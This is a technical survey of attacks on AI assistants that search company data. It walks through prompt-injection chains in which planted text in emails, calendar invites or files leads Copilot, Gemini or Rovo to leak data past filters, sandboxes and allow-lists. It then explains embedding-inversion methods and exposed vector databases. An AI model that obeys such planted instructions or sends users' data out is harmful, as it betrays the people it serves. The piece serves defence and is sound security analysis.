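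In another chain, Copilot wrote a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing an address that included the data. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* reports that Microsoft's background services then requested that address, and could do so even after the chat ended. The remaining chain used the sandbox, a supposedly isolated environment where Copilot runs Python code. According to Microsoft's documentation, the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic, but the researchers found a way to send data from it directly.

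Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft patched them between 17 September and 15 November. When Infosecurity Magazine wrote about them, public vulnerability databases had details of only the sandbox flaw, which Microsoft had rated 8.6, so outsiders had less information for checking the other two. Cato's researchers used AI agents to generate and test the malicious prompts, which suggests that finding such chains may become easier.

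In June 2026, between these two disclosures, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described an attack chain that stole emails, login codes and files from Copilot after a single click. The attack began with text supplied through a crafted link rather than text in a store, so closing every route into the mailbox would not have stopped it, but a stricter limit on outgoing requests might have.

### Gemini's calendar and Atlassian's Rovo

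In January 2026 the security company Miggo disclosed an attack on Google's Gemini assistant that sent no data to an outside server. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. When the victim later asks Gemini a harmless question, such as whether she has any meetings on Tuesday, Gemini reads the description while checking her events. The attacker doesn't need to manipulate embeddings to get the description retrieved, because a question about the day's schedule brings in that day's events.

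The instructions had Gemini summarise all of the victim's meetings for a day and put the summary in the description of a new event. Gemini then told the victim that the time slot was free, according to Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026). Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could read the summary in the new event. Where the settings kept new events private, the attacker would have received nothing even if Gemini followed the instructions.

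Google already used a separate, isolated model to detect malicious prompts, but it missed this one because the instructions appeared innocuous, according to Dataconomy's *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* (2026). Miggo's attack also bypassed defences Google had added after another company, SafeBreach, showed in August 2025 that a calendar invitation could take control of Gemini's agents. Google confirmed Miggo's finding and has since added more mitigations.

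Rovo is an AI agent that works across the software company Atlassian's products, including Jira, which tracks tasks and support tickets, and Confluence, which holds internal documents. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* demonstrates an attack that begins when a user uploads a guide found online, which contains hidden instructions, and asks Rovo to organise some tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence as requested, then adds what it finds to a web address on the attacker's site and opens that address. Its page-opening tool had no protection against addresses the agent had composed itself, and no step required the user's approval.

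This demonstration did not test whether planted text would be retrieved from a store, because the user supplied the hostile file. PromptArmor says the source of the text doesn't matter and lists support tickets as another possible source. That is plausible, since the tool would behave the same way whatever text led the model to use it, but a planted ticket would first have to rank high enough to be retrieved.

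The attack worked even when an administrator had switched off web search for the whole organisation, because the switch disabled searching but not the tool for opening search results. A user who came back to the chat later would see the suggested changes to the tickets but no sign of the theft. Rovo also displayed Markdown images, which gave an attacker a second way to send data out. PromptArmor reported the flaws to Atlassian on 23 May 2026 and published its findings more than two months later, after Atlassian had stopped responding. Rovo was still vulnerable when the findings were published.

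This is different from RovoBlast, which Varonis published in August 2026 and Atlassian has fixed. RovoBlast also ended with Rovo sending company data to the public web, but it started with a crafted link that filled in the user's prompt, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*. A fix for that link would not necessarily affect instructions hidden in a file.

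### Demonstrations and criminal attacks

Researchers built every chain described above to report it, though press coverage can obscure this. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026), for example, is about ReLeak, which was the work of Cato's research team. Microsoft found no exploitation of EchoLeak, and Cato knew of no customers affected by ReLeak. These statements are some evidence, but not proof, that nobody has used such an attack. Microsoft's is the stronger evidence because a vendor can search its own server logs. However, EchoLeak kept its own email out of the citations, and the attack on Rovo left nothing visible in the chat, so a victim might have nothing to report.

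Planted instructions exist outside research. In the web study that Rai cites, Khodayari and colleagues scanned 1.2 billion addresses and confirmed about 15,300 instances on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page for every 100,000 addresses. About 70% of the instances were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments and metadata. The count doesn't establish why people planted the instructions or whether any model followed them.

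Rai also cites Unit 42, the threat-research team at Palo Alto Networks, for cases in which hidden text on web pages led AI agents to start payments, delete databases and approve scam content. These cases are closer to crime than anything in the Copilot, Gemini or Rovo disclosures. But they involve agents reading the open web, so a company whose assistant searches only internal documents can't infer its own risk from them.

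### Marking text and training models to rank it

The easiest defence is to mark untrusted text. The developer puts each retrieved passage between delimiters and adds a standing instruction to treat everything between them only as information. An attacker who guesses the delimiter can write a false end marker and continue outside it, so the developer should generate a random one for each request. A stronger version changes the passage itself, for example by putting an unusual character between all its words, so that the mark runs throughout the text.

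Marking gives the model better evidence about where text came from but doesn't control how the model uses that evidence. Rai makes the same criticism of standing instructions that forbid taking orders from retrieved text, saying they reduce the risk but depend on the model to separate data from instructions. A 2023 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, which Rai summarises, tested five families of attack against ten defences and found that many simple filters and instruction-based defences worked poorly against the stronger attacks. Models have changed a lot since then, so the benchmark is better evidence about the method than about current success rates.

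Developers can also train the model to rank instructions. They give it examples in which the developer's instructions, the user's request and retrieved text conflict, and reward it for following the higher-ranked one. After enough examples, the model should usually ignore a line in a ticket that contradicts the developer's instructions. Marking changes only the model's input, while this training changes its behaviour. It works best when the conflict is obvious. Miggo's invitation contained instructions to write a meeting summary and create a new event, both normal tasks for a calendar assistant, so ranking helps only if the model detects that the user never asked for them.

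NVIDIA recommends sanitising text before it enters the store, much as developers do to prevent database attacks, and restricting its format and length. This works well for the book application, where an entry should be a title and anything longer is suspicious, but badly for emails and support tickets, which have no fixed form and often contain legitimate instructions.

### Detectors

A detector is a separate program that reads retrieved text and decides whether to let it through. This is hard because the same words can be harmless in one place and hostile in another. Rai gives the example of a sentence telling the reader to delete all previous output, which belongs in a manual for disk software but is suspicious in a news story. A detector that reads only the passage can't take account of what the user asked.

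Rai trained a small language model, with about half a billion parameters, to take the question and the retrieved text together as input. A larger model wrote 5,233 examples, and a second large model from a different family labelled them again without access to the first model's labels. Rai trained the small model only on the 95% of examples where the labels matched, and tested it on 659 others. A further test used 120 pairs in which the same sentence appeared once in a harmless setting and once as an attack, and a detector scored on a pair only if it classified both correctly.

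| Detector | Attacks caught | Pairs with both halves right |
|---|---|---|
| Rai's trained model | 99.4% | 75% |
| ProtectAI's public injection classifier | 88.8% | 54% |
| Keyword filter | 68.8% | 17.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B, Meta's general safety filter | 43.7% | 27% |

Rai's model wrongly flagged 2.6% of harmless examples. Prompt-Guard-86M, which Meta built to detect prompt injection, caught 90% of attacks but flagged 69% of harmless examples, largely because it reacted to ordinary instructional text. The small model without Rai's training caught only 11.6% of attacks, so the improvement came from the training.

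The detector's 75% on the paired test is more informative than its 99.4%. With 659 test examples in all, the higher figure means it missed at most four attacks, and the test attacks came from the same generator as the training data. The paired test is closer to EchoLeak, where the wording was innocent and only the setting made it an attack. The detector also caught almost none of PoisonedRAG's false facts, which contain no instructions.

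Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alerts. Suppose the support assistant answers 10,000 questions a day and ten of them retrieve a planted instruction. At Rai's rates, the detector would catch nearly all ten but also flag about 260 harmless prompts. Staff who reviewed every alert would find that about 26 out of 27 were false. If the system dropped flagged passages instead, some customers would get worse answers. The check also takes 0.3 to 0.4 seconds per request, well above Rai's target of 0.1 seconds.

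Rai doesn't claim that the detector is robust against an attacker who studies it. Performance against such attackers matters more than performance on a fixed test set, because *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that attacks adapted to a particular defence get past filters that looked strong against standard attacks. A detector is still worth having, since it stops careless attacks and its alerts may expose a careful attacker's early attempts, but a threat model shouldn't count it as a security boundary.

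### Designs that limit a fooled model

The remaining defences assume that the model will sometimes follow a planted instruction, so they limit what it can do as a result. The invented company could write its email tool so that the reply always goes to the address on the ticket, whatever the model outputs. The account lookup could accept only the account of the customer who is asking, and the search could return only pages that customer is allowed to read. The company could also send replies as plain text, without images or outside links. A planted ticket could still make the assistant give a rude or false answer, but could no longer make it send one customer's details to another.

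These limits depend on the code that enforces them. Microsoft's list of allowed image hosts was a sensible control, but it failed because one of those hosts would fetch pages from anywhere. The sandbox was supposed to have no route to the outside but had one, and Rovo's web-search switch turned off the wrong half of the feature. Such bugs are easier to deal with than a model's tendency to follow injected instructions, because engineers can find the route, close it and test that it stays closed. But every new feature may add another route. EchoLeak sent data out through an image, and a year and a half later ReLeak could also use generated files and a code sandbox.

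For this reason, it also helps to limit what the model can access. Infosecurity Magazine reported that after RovoBlast, Varonis advised customers to disconnect unused integrations, turn off browsing agents that teams don't depend on, and keep legal, HR and finance material out of the assistant's scope. Atlassian's customers could not remove Rovo entirely.

A more thorough design uses one model to plan and another to read retrieved text. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Anna the delivery address in Ben's latest email. The planning model receives only this request and writes a short program to find the email, extract the address and send it to Anna. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address. The program copies the result into the message without showing it to the planning model. If Ben's email contains a planted instruction, the second model may return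 the wrong text, but the message still goes to Anna and no other files are opened. Because the program's steps are fixed before the email is read, this protection doesn't depend on either model's judgement.

This design makes the assistant less flexible. If the user asks it to do whatever Ben's email requests, the planning model can't write the program without reading the email, and the protection is lost. Many of the tasks people most want to hand over are like this, including much of customer support.

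As a fallback, developers often ask users to approve risky actions. This could have exposed the Gemini attack if the approval request had shown the new event's description and the user had read it. It would not have stopped EchoLeak, in which the user's browser loaded an image and there was no action to approve. People who see dozens of approval requests a day also tend to stop reading them, so developers should request approval only for actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as a payment or an email to a new address.

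## How text is reconstructed from embeddings

Controls that limit what an assistant can do after a prompt injection don't protect a copied embedding store, because attackers run embedding inversion on their own computers. The Gradient's *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?*, written by one of the researchers behind the best-known inversion method, describes a company that keeps its text to itself and sends only vectors to a hosted database. Someone might break into the database, or the provider might sell the data to advertisers. What an attacker or buyer can learn depends mostly on the length and subject of the original texts and on their access to the embedding model.

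### Room for the text

An embedding has far more capacity than its source text needs. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small turns any text into 1,536 numbers of 32 bits each, or 49,152 bits in total. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most log₂ 32,000 bits, or about 15, so a 32-token text needs about 480 bits, a hundredth of the embedding's capacity. A 300-word chunk, at roughly 400 tokens, would need about 6,000 bits, and only a text of more than 3,000 tokens would exceed the capacity.

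Whether an embedding retains the wording of its text depends on what training preserves. Training pulls paraphrases of a sentence close together, but the small distances that remain can reflect the wording. If every paraphrase had exactly the same vector, nobody could recover the wording. Changing the refund limit on the invented company's wiki page would move the page's vector slightly, and an attacker with the full-precision numbers may be able to exploit even a very small change.

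### vec2text, step by step

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, introduced vec2text, the method that most later attacks build on or compete with. They treat inversion as a search. Given a stolen vector *v* and the embedding model *E*, the attacker looks for the text whose own embedding is most similar to *v*:

*x̂* = argmax over *x* of cos(*E*(*x*), *v*)

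There are about 10¹⁴⁴ possible texts of 32 tokens, so the attacker can't try them all and needs a model that makes good guesses. To train one, the attacker runs millions of public texts through *E* and teaches a language model to write each text from its vector. Morris and colleagues used five million Wikipedia passages and a model with about 235 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A second model, the corrector, learns to improve the first model's guesses. Each stolen vector then goes through a loop:

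1. The first model writes a guess from *v* alone.
2. The attacker sends the guess to the embedding model and gets back its vector, *v̂*.
3. The attacker compares *v̂* with *v* by computing their cosine and the difference *v* − *v̂*, which indicates how the guess is off.
4. The corrector takes *v*, *v̂*, the difference and the words of the guess, and writes a new version.
5. The attacker keeps the new version if its vector is closer to *v*, and returns to step 2. The loop ends when the cosine stops improving or after a set number of rounds.

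One example in the paper is a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen.

| Round | Cosine with the target | Birth date in the guess | Birthplace in the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen |
| 2 | 0.99 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland |
| 3 | 0.99 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen |
| 4 | 1.00 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen |

The third guess differed from the original only by a comma, and the fourth matched it exactly. If a guess's embedding has a cosine similarity of exactly 1 with the target embedding, an attacker can be confident that the guess is the original text without a copy to check against, assuming that different texts don't share a vector. Earlier research had found unrelated texts with very similar vectors, but Morris and colleagues saw no sign that this caused problems for their attack.

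The first guess alone was never exactly right. Fifty rounds of correction recovered 41% of texts exactly. Beam search, which kept several candidate texts in each round instead of one, raised this to 92%. Much of the accuracy came from the embedding model's feedback. In a separate comparison after 50 rounds, the version that re-embedded its guesses recovered 52% of texts exactly, while one that corrected them without re-embedding recovered 4%. The first guess mattered much less, since starting from random tokens worked almost as well.

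The 92% result is from 2023 and was obtained under favourable conditions. The researchers cut the texts to 32 tokens, or about 24 words, and took them from the same kind of source as the training data. The embedding model was GTR-base, an open model built for search. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the method exactly recovered 61% of web passages of the same length.

*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the GTR-base experiment and got 94%, using the inversion models that Morris and colleagues had released instead of training new ones. This confirms that the released models perform as reported, but it doesn't show that others could train equally good ones.

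### Length and subject

Recovery gets worse quickly as texts get longer. With ada-002, exact recovery of web passages fell from 61% at 32 tokens to 8% at about 81 tokens, even though Morris and colleagues trained a separate model for the longer passages.

Part of this drop comes from the measure itself. If a method got each token right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it would reproduce 52% of 32-token texts perfectly, 19% of 81-token texts and almost no 400-token texts. BLEU gives credit for partial matches by scoring, from 0 to 100, how many short runs of words a reconstruction shares with the original. The next table gives BLEU scores for an inversion model that Morris and colleagues trained on MS MARCO, the collection of web passages, and applied to ada-002 vectors.

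| Collection | Average length in tokens | BLEU (Morris and colleagues) | BLEU (Seputis and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 16 | 95.5 | 95.1 |
| Signal1M, tweets | 24 | 80.7 | 57.7 |
| MS MARCO, web passages | 72 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| Climate-FEVER, Wikipedia text | 73 | 44.9 | 54.8 |
| Natural Questions, Wikipedia text | 95 | 32.7 | 14.7 |
| BioASQ, biomedical abstracts | 127 | 22.8 | 8.6 |
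| TREC-News, news articles | 128 | 14.5 | 7.9 |

The differences between the two columns may come from sample size, since some of the original results came from as few as 90 texts, or from different versions of the inversion model. But the values in both columns fall steeply from the shortest texts to the longest.

The subject of the text also affects reconstruction, though its effect is hard to separate from that of length because the collections differ in both. The closest comparison is between MS MARCO, which the model was trained on, and Climate-FEVER, whose texts are almost the same length. Reconstructions of Climate-FEVER texts scored 15 BLEU points lower than those of MS MARCO texts in the original study, and 3 points lower when the study was repeated.

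The researchers cut every text at 128 tokens, or about 100 words, and Morris and colleagues say they did not investigate anything longer. These figures therefore do not apply to a chunk of several hundred words, such as the refund page. Judging by the longest texts tested, an attacker would recover the subject and many of the words but few complete sentences. At 128 tokens, reconstructions of news articles shared roughly half their words with the source text in the original study, and about a third in the repetition.

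But many stored texts are much shorter than that. Ticket subject lines, chat messages and the customer questions in a semantic cache often have fewer than 30 tokens, and inversion recovers such short texts best. A company that embeds its customers' questions separately from its documents may therefore expose the questions more than the documents.

An inversion model also works best on texts of the length it was trained on. Seputis and colleagues applied the 128-token model for ada-002 to 32-token passages and recovered only 5% of them exactly, whereas Morris and colleagues had reported 61% with a model trained for that length. An attacker can get around this by training models for different lengths.

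Seputis and colleagues also embedded leaked passwords, 1,000 at each of three strengths, to test whether inversion works on text with little meaning. The inversion model for ada-002 recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones, although it had not been trained on passwords. The model for GTR-base recovered none, and the reason is unclear. Each password was embedded alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether one in the middle of a long support ticket could be recovered.

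### Commercial embedding models

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) adapted vec2text to OpenAI's newer text-embedding-3-small and to Mistral's mistral-embed, and tested both alongside GTR-base. They used 800 samples of each of five types of text: general instructions to a chatbot, paraphrases of those instructions, instructions about health, Wikipedia passages, and short pieces of code. Every sample was 60 to 80 characters long, or about a dozen words of prose. The attack used up to five correction rounds and no beam search.

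This table gives the share of texts that the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces:

| Type of text | GTR-base | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 47.4% | 31.6% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% | 19.8% | 12.6% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 14.4% | 9.9% |
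| Code | 6.0% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

The health figure, the most prominent in the paper's summary, comes from chatbot instructions rather than medical records. Elaasar and Lopes selected them from a public collection by searching for words such as "symptom" and "hospital". Many may follow the same pattern, such as a question about the symptoms of some disease. A language model can complete familiar phrasing with little information from the vector, though the name of the disease presumably still has to come from the vector. Support tickets are also repetitive, so a customer's one-line question about a double charge may be closer to these instructions than to the Wikipedia passages.

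When a language model reworded each general instruction while keeping its meaning, exact recovery fell for all three embedding models, possibly because the inversion model tends to produce common wording and misses less usual ways of saying the same thing. Code was hardest to recover. This may be because its punctuation has to be exactly right or because the training texts were web passages, but the study didn't test which of these made the difference.

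GTR-base appears in both studies, and its result for Wikipedia text fell from 92% to 9%. Because the embedding model was the same, the attack settings and the texts must account for the difference, so these lower figures don't show that newer embedding models are safer. Elaasar and Lopes used five rounds instead of 50 and left out beam search, which had more than doubled exact recovery in the earlier study. They also trained on passages of up to 128 tokens and tested on much shorter texts, the kind of mismatch that hurt the ada-002 model in the repetition study. An attacker who used more rounds, beam search and training texts closer in length to the targets would probably recover more.

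Training an inverter on five GPUs took 32 hours for GTR-base and about 61 hours for each commercial model. That is roughly 300 GPU-hours for each commercial model and 773 for all three models. If renting a GPU cost a dollar an hour, an attacker could train an inverter for text-embedding-3-small for about $300, plus the price of the embeddings. The same inverter would work on any store that used that embedding model with the same settings, so the cost per victim could be small.

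Elaasar and Lopes trained each inversion model once and report no margins of error. With 800 samples, the random choice of texts could shift the 47.4% by about 3.5 percentage points either way, which is small compared with the gaps between text types for the OpenAI model. A second training run could also shift it, by an unknown amount. They tested only English text and one method of attack, so they don't claim to rank the three embedding models by privacy. They also didn't test the inversion model without the real vector, which would have measured how much it can guess.

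### High scores and missing facts

Researchers often report how similar a reconstruction is to the original, but a company usually wants to know whether a particular name or number leaked. Elaasar and Lopes also measured BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the words of two texts in context. It was above 87 out of 100 for every type of prose and every embedding model, even where exact recovery was below 10%. They note that the score doesn't measure whether sensitive details such as names and numbers were recovered, and they didn't measure that separately.

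If the refund page sets the limit at $300 and the reconstruction gives it as $800, the wrong digit would hardly affect BLEU, BERTScore or the cosine. The second guess about Nabo Gass had a cosine of 0.99 even though its birthday and town were wrong. Because the cosine was below 1, an attacker would know that something was wrong, but not which words.

The exact-recovery rate can also badly understate the harm. Morris and colleagues tested vec2text on hospital notes in which other researchers had put invented names where the patients' names had been removed. The attack recovered only 26% of the notes exactly, but it got 89% of the full names right. Some of the wrong names were close, such as "Arpson" for "Arntson". These were favourable cases, since every note contained a name and was at most 32 tokens long.

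Low scores don't rule out a leak either. Morris and colleagues point out that someone might infer a patient's area of treatment from an embedding that yields almost none of the original wording. Anyone who bases a threat model on published measurements should therefore specify which facts need protecting and look for results on facts of that kind. Few such results exist apart from those on the hospital notes and the passwords.

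### What the attacker needs

Every inversion attack starts from a stolen vector. Vec2text also needs millions of text-vector pairs and repeated queries to the embedding model during the attack. If the model is a public commercial service, the attacker can make the pairs by sending it public text. Morris and colleagues estimated that embedding five million 70-token documents would cost $35 at 2023 prices. The need for pairs is therefore not prohibitive in that case, although *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes it that way. It is a real obstacle when the company runs a private embedding model that outsiders can't query.

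*Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect* (2023) introduced GEIA, which also learns from pairs. It feeds the vector to a text-generating model, which writes a sentence in one pass with no correction. *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025) says the attack assumes only that the attacker has a collection of sentences and can run them through the victim's embedding model.

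When Morris and colleagues tested this approach, it had a BLEU score of 1, against 97 for vec2text. But in one example from the original GEIA paper, the reconstructions from all five embedding models included the writer's love of plants, and three of the five included the writer's environmental activism. Those details could matter to the writer even if the rest of the reconstructed sentence was wrong.

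#### A few leaked pairs

Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, reduced the number of pairs to between one and 1,000. The attacker trains a text generator once, on public text and the attacker's own embedding model, which took about three hours on one graphics card. What remains is to convert the victim's vectors into vectors that this generator can use. For the leaked texts, the attacker has the victim's vectors, *E*_V, and computes the corresponding vectors from the attacker's own model, *E*_A. Ordinary least squares then gives the matrix *W* that best turns one set into the other:

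*W* = (*E*_Vᵀ *E*_V)⁻¹ *E*_Vᵀ *E*_A

The attacker multiplies each remaining stolen vector by *W* and passes the result to the generator. Calculating *W* requires the leaked texts as well as their vectors, because *E*_A comes from the texts. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) lists only leaked vectors as a requirement, which doesn't match the method Chen and colleagues describe.

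An outsider might create such pairs without breaking in first. At the invented company, an attacker could file a hundred tickets through the public form and keep copies. If the attacker later obtained the vectors, the dates or identifiers stored with them might show which vectors came from those tickets. The attacker would then have pairs from the company's own embedding model, even if that model were private.

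Chen and colleagues claim in their abstract that one pair is enough for a partially successful attack, but their results support this only weakly. They measure success by Rouge-L, which scores the longest sequence of words that the reconstruction and the original share in the same order. One pair gave a score of about 10 out of 100, compared with 7 for random vectors. Thirty pairs gave more than 20. With 1,000 pairs, the score for two OpenAI models was about 41, against a ceiling of 54 when the generator worked directly on the attacker's own vectors. On text from a different source than the training data, scores with 1,000 pairs fell to between 15 and 22.

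Chen and colleagues also report cosines above 0.9 for the OpenAI models. These compare the converted vector with the attacker's own vector for the same text, before any text is generated, so they don't measure the accuracy of the recovered text. The attack was much weaker at recovering facts. For OpenAI vectors, it scored 22 out of 100 on names, places, dates and similar items, including 34 for organisations and 14 for dates.

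Foreign-language text offers little extra protection. When Chen and colleagues applied an English-trained generator to the vector of a French phrase about a compound made only of carbon, it produced an English phrase with nearly the same meaning, which could be more useful to an attacker who doesn't read French.

*Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024), or TEIA, also starts from leaked pairs of text and embeddings and never queries the victim's embedding model. It trains a stand-in for that model and attacks the stand-in. Its Rouge-L scores on unfamiliar text were between 10 and 18.

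#### Queries alone

Zero2Text needs no leaked pairs and no training before the attack, but the attacker must be able to query the victim's embedding model. It builds each text one token at a time. A small language model generates candidates for the next token, and the attacker's own embedding model computes a vector for each version of the sentence so far. A matrix converts these vectors into estimates of what the victim's model would produce, the reverse of the conversion in ALGEN. The attacker sends only the most promising versions to the victim's model, uses the returned vectors to improve the matrix, and keeps the versions that are plausible English and close to the stolen vector. The estimates improve as the sentence grows, so the attacker sends fewer queries at later steps.

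Kim and colleagues tested Zero2Text on 200 web passages and 200 medical texts. On embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, it had a Rouge-L score of 26 for the web passages and 25 for the medical texts, while ALGEN scored 15 and 14. Vec2text scored between 8 and 9, but they had trained it on 1,000 pairs instead of the millions it was designed for. The comparison is useful for judging what an attacker with very little data could recover, but it doesn't show that Zero2Text recovers more than a fully trained vec2text. Kim and colleagues also did not measure exact recovery.

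*Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) describes a method that reconstructs text from the vector without sending guesses back to the embedding model. Avoiding these queries would make an attack harder to notice, because the embedding provider's records would contain no stream of odd half-sentences. The reconstruction model presumably still has to be trained beforehand on pairs of texts and embeddings.

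#### Vectors from an unknown model

An attacker might have vectors from an embedding model but no matching texts and no way to query the model. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes vec2vec, which learns to translate vectors from one embedding model into those of another without training on pairs of vectors for the same text. It relies on different embedding models arranging texts in similar ways, even when their vectors look unrelated. Small networks convert each model's vectors into a shared form in which two vectors for the same text are close together.

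In one test, the translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 to the vectors GTR-base produced for the same texts. The correct vector was the closest match in 99% of cases. Without translation, the correct vector ranked 4,169th on average, about what random ranking would give among roughly 8,000 candidates.

This is a strong result for matching, but the output is still a vector. To get text, the attacker has to run an inverter for the second model on it, and 0.80 is a rough starting point, lower than the score of the first guess about Nabo Gass. Translation could therefore reveal a document's topic well before it reveals a detail such as a refund limit.

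| Method | Pairs of texts and vectors | Queries to the victim's embedding model |
|---|---|---|
| Vec2text | Millions, which the attacker can make by querying | In training and in every correction round |
| GEIA | About 100,000, made the same way | In training only |
| TEIA | Up to about 8,000, leaked | None |
| ALGEN | 1 to 1,000, leaked or made by querying | None if the pairs leaked |
| Zero2Text | None | While writing each text |
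| Vec2vec | None | None, but it needs a second model and an inverter for it |

A company that uses a public embedding model can't do much about the first column, but it has more control over who can obtain the vectors and whether they keep full precision.

### Identifying the embedding model

Several of these attacks require the attacker to know which embedding model produced the vectors. The length of a vector narrows this down. GTR-base produces vectors of 768 numbers, mistral-embed 1,024 and text-embedding-3-large 3,072. A vector of 1,536 numbers could come from either ada-002 or text-embedding-3-small. To decide between them, an attacker could use both models to embed a text that is almost certainly in the store, such as a public help page, and look for a stolen vector whose cosine similarity to one of the results is close to 1. This works only if the attacker splits the page into chunks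 the same way the company did.

Raelijohn and colleagues show that an attacker can also identify the model before stealing anything. Their attacker sends questions to a search system and sees which documents come back, but not their order, their scores or any vectors. The attacker runs the same questions over a copy of the same documents with each candidate embedding model, and measures the overlap between the two sets of results with the Jaccard index:

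*J* = |*S*_v ∩ *S*_c| / |*S*_v ∪ *S*_c|

where *S*_v is the set from the victim's system and *S*_c the set from the candidate. If the victim returns documents A, B and C and the candidate returns A, B and D, they share two documents out of four, so *J* is 0.5 and the attacker rules that candidate out. The attacker continues until only one model is left.

Ordinary questions are often poor for telling embedding models apart because good models tend to rank the same documents highest. Raelijohn and colleagues therefore tried strings of random letters, bare instructions such as "Short answer only", and questions about the system itself. No document answers these well, so small differences between embedding models are more likely to change the results. Some of the queries still distinguished the models when the system used a reranker, and the method also worked on a RAG system whose language model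 tended to reject input that wasn't a proper question.

The method works only if the attacker has the same documents and the correct model is on the attacker's list, which is likely if the company uses a well-known commercial one. An attacker can get the documents if the assistant searches Wikipedia or published medical papers. The invented company's assistant searches a private wiki and private tickets, so an outsider couldn't repeat its searches. But an outsider who had filed enough tickets and then obtained the vectors could use ALGEN without learning the model's name.

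## Read and write access to the embedding store, and its defences

Embedding inversion is an attacker's best option only where vectors are stored separately from their text. Vector databases generally hold both, according to Orca Security, a cloud-security company that searched for ones exposed to the internet.

Vectors can still become separated from their text in several ways. If the invented company sends only vectors to its database supplier, the supplier's replicas and backups also hold only vectors. An analyst might export the vectors to group complaints by subject and leave the file on a laptop. If staff delete a ticket but forget its vector, the vector may be the only remaining record of what the customer wrote.

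### Databases left open

Most documented exposures involve a database with no password. Chroma, a popular open-source vector database, requires no login unless its operator turns one on. In April 2025 the security company UpGuard found 1,170 Chroma databases reachable from the internet, 406 of which returned data to an anonymous visitor. Most of the 406 held little beyond experiments, but some seemed to be supplying data to real chatbots. One contained customer-support chat logs, which its owner had apparently loaded to improve a bot. Another, belonging to a small Russian chatbot service called My Jedai, exposed personal information about Canva Creators, who make designs for the graphics company Canva. UpGuard's *The Force that Surrounds Us* (2025) reports that My Jedai closed the database within a day of hearing about the exposure on 1 May 2025.

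Other counts are hard to compare with UpGuard's. BetaNews' *Publicly available GenAI development apps open to exploitation* (2024) reports that in August 2024 Legit Security found corporate or private data, including company emails and financial records, on 30 unprotected servers. Trend Micro (2025) warned of thousands of exposed AI servers in July 2025, and a press release carried by Cybersecurity Asia puts the number of Chroma servers without authentication at just over 200. Foxxe Labs' *2 Million Hosts Exposed* cites a later count of 2,500 reachable Chroma servers between September and December 2025, but doesn't give the number that lacked a login. The figures therefore don't establish that the problem doubled in 2025. It did continue, as LeakIX's *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026) mentions uranium-mining documents that anyone could search.

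The worst case comes from Orca Security, which found an open database of support tickets. Customers had pasted their passwords into the tickets, and Orca's researchers used those passwords to log in to the customers' accounts on other services. Orca doesn't say how many open databases it found, and it sells a product that detects them, but the same thing could plausibly happen to any company that indexes its tickets.

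A password isn't always enough to protect the database. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer disclosed a Chroma flaw that could let an attacker without a login run code on a vulnerable server exposed to the internet, according to ThaiCERT's *Critical ChromaDB Vulnerability Could Allow Attackers to Take Over Servers* (2026). The database should therefore sit on a private network that only the application can reach.

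### Copied permissions and shared indexes

Even a well-protected database can give legitimate users documents they aren't allowed to read, because the wiki's access rules aren't copied with the page. To preserve those rules, ingestion has to attach the list of permitted groups to every chunk, and the search has to compare that list with the user's groups.

The copied list goes out of date. If it refreshes every night and the head of support restricts a page at nine in the morning, the assistant may show that page to the wrong people all day. Checking every candidate chunk against the wiki's current permissions at search time would be slow, so a reasonable compromise is to filter by the copied list and then check only the few top-ranked chunks.

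The database also has to exclude records the user may not read before it ranks matches. Suppose a tenant owns 2% of the records in a shared index, and the system takes the five best matches overall, then drops those the tenant may not read. If ownership had no bearing on rank, all five would be dropped about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). The real figure is probably lower, since a tenant's questions tend to match its own documents, but many searches would still return nothing, and a developer may be tempted to loosen the filter in response.

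A shared index keeps tenants' data separate only if every query filters by tenant. One new feature that omits the filter could expose everyone's records. With a separate index and separate credentials for each tenant, the same mistake would return only the tenant's own data. This costs more to run, particularly with thousands of small tenants, so some companies may reserve it for customers with the most sensitive data.

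### Deletion

When a document is deleted from the wiki, a program has to find every chunk it produced in order to delete the vectors, so each chunk needs a document identifier. Edits can also leave outdated vectors behind. If the refund page shrinks from four chunks to three and ingestion overwrites only the first three, the fourth stays searchable with the old text.

Many vector databases also mark a deleted vector as hidden and remove it later, because removing it from the search index immediately can damage the links between its neighbours. Until it is removed, any copy of the disk will contain the vector, and backups may keep it for months. An operator can encrypt each customer's records under a separate key and destroy the key when the customer leaves, which makes all remaining copies unreadable.

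### Guessing instead of inverting

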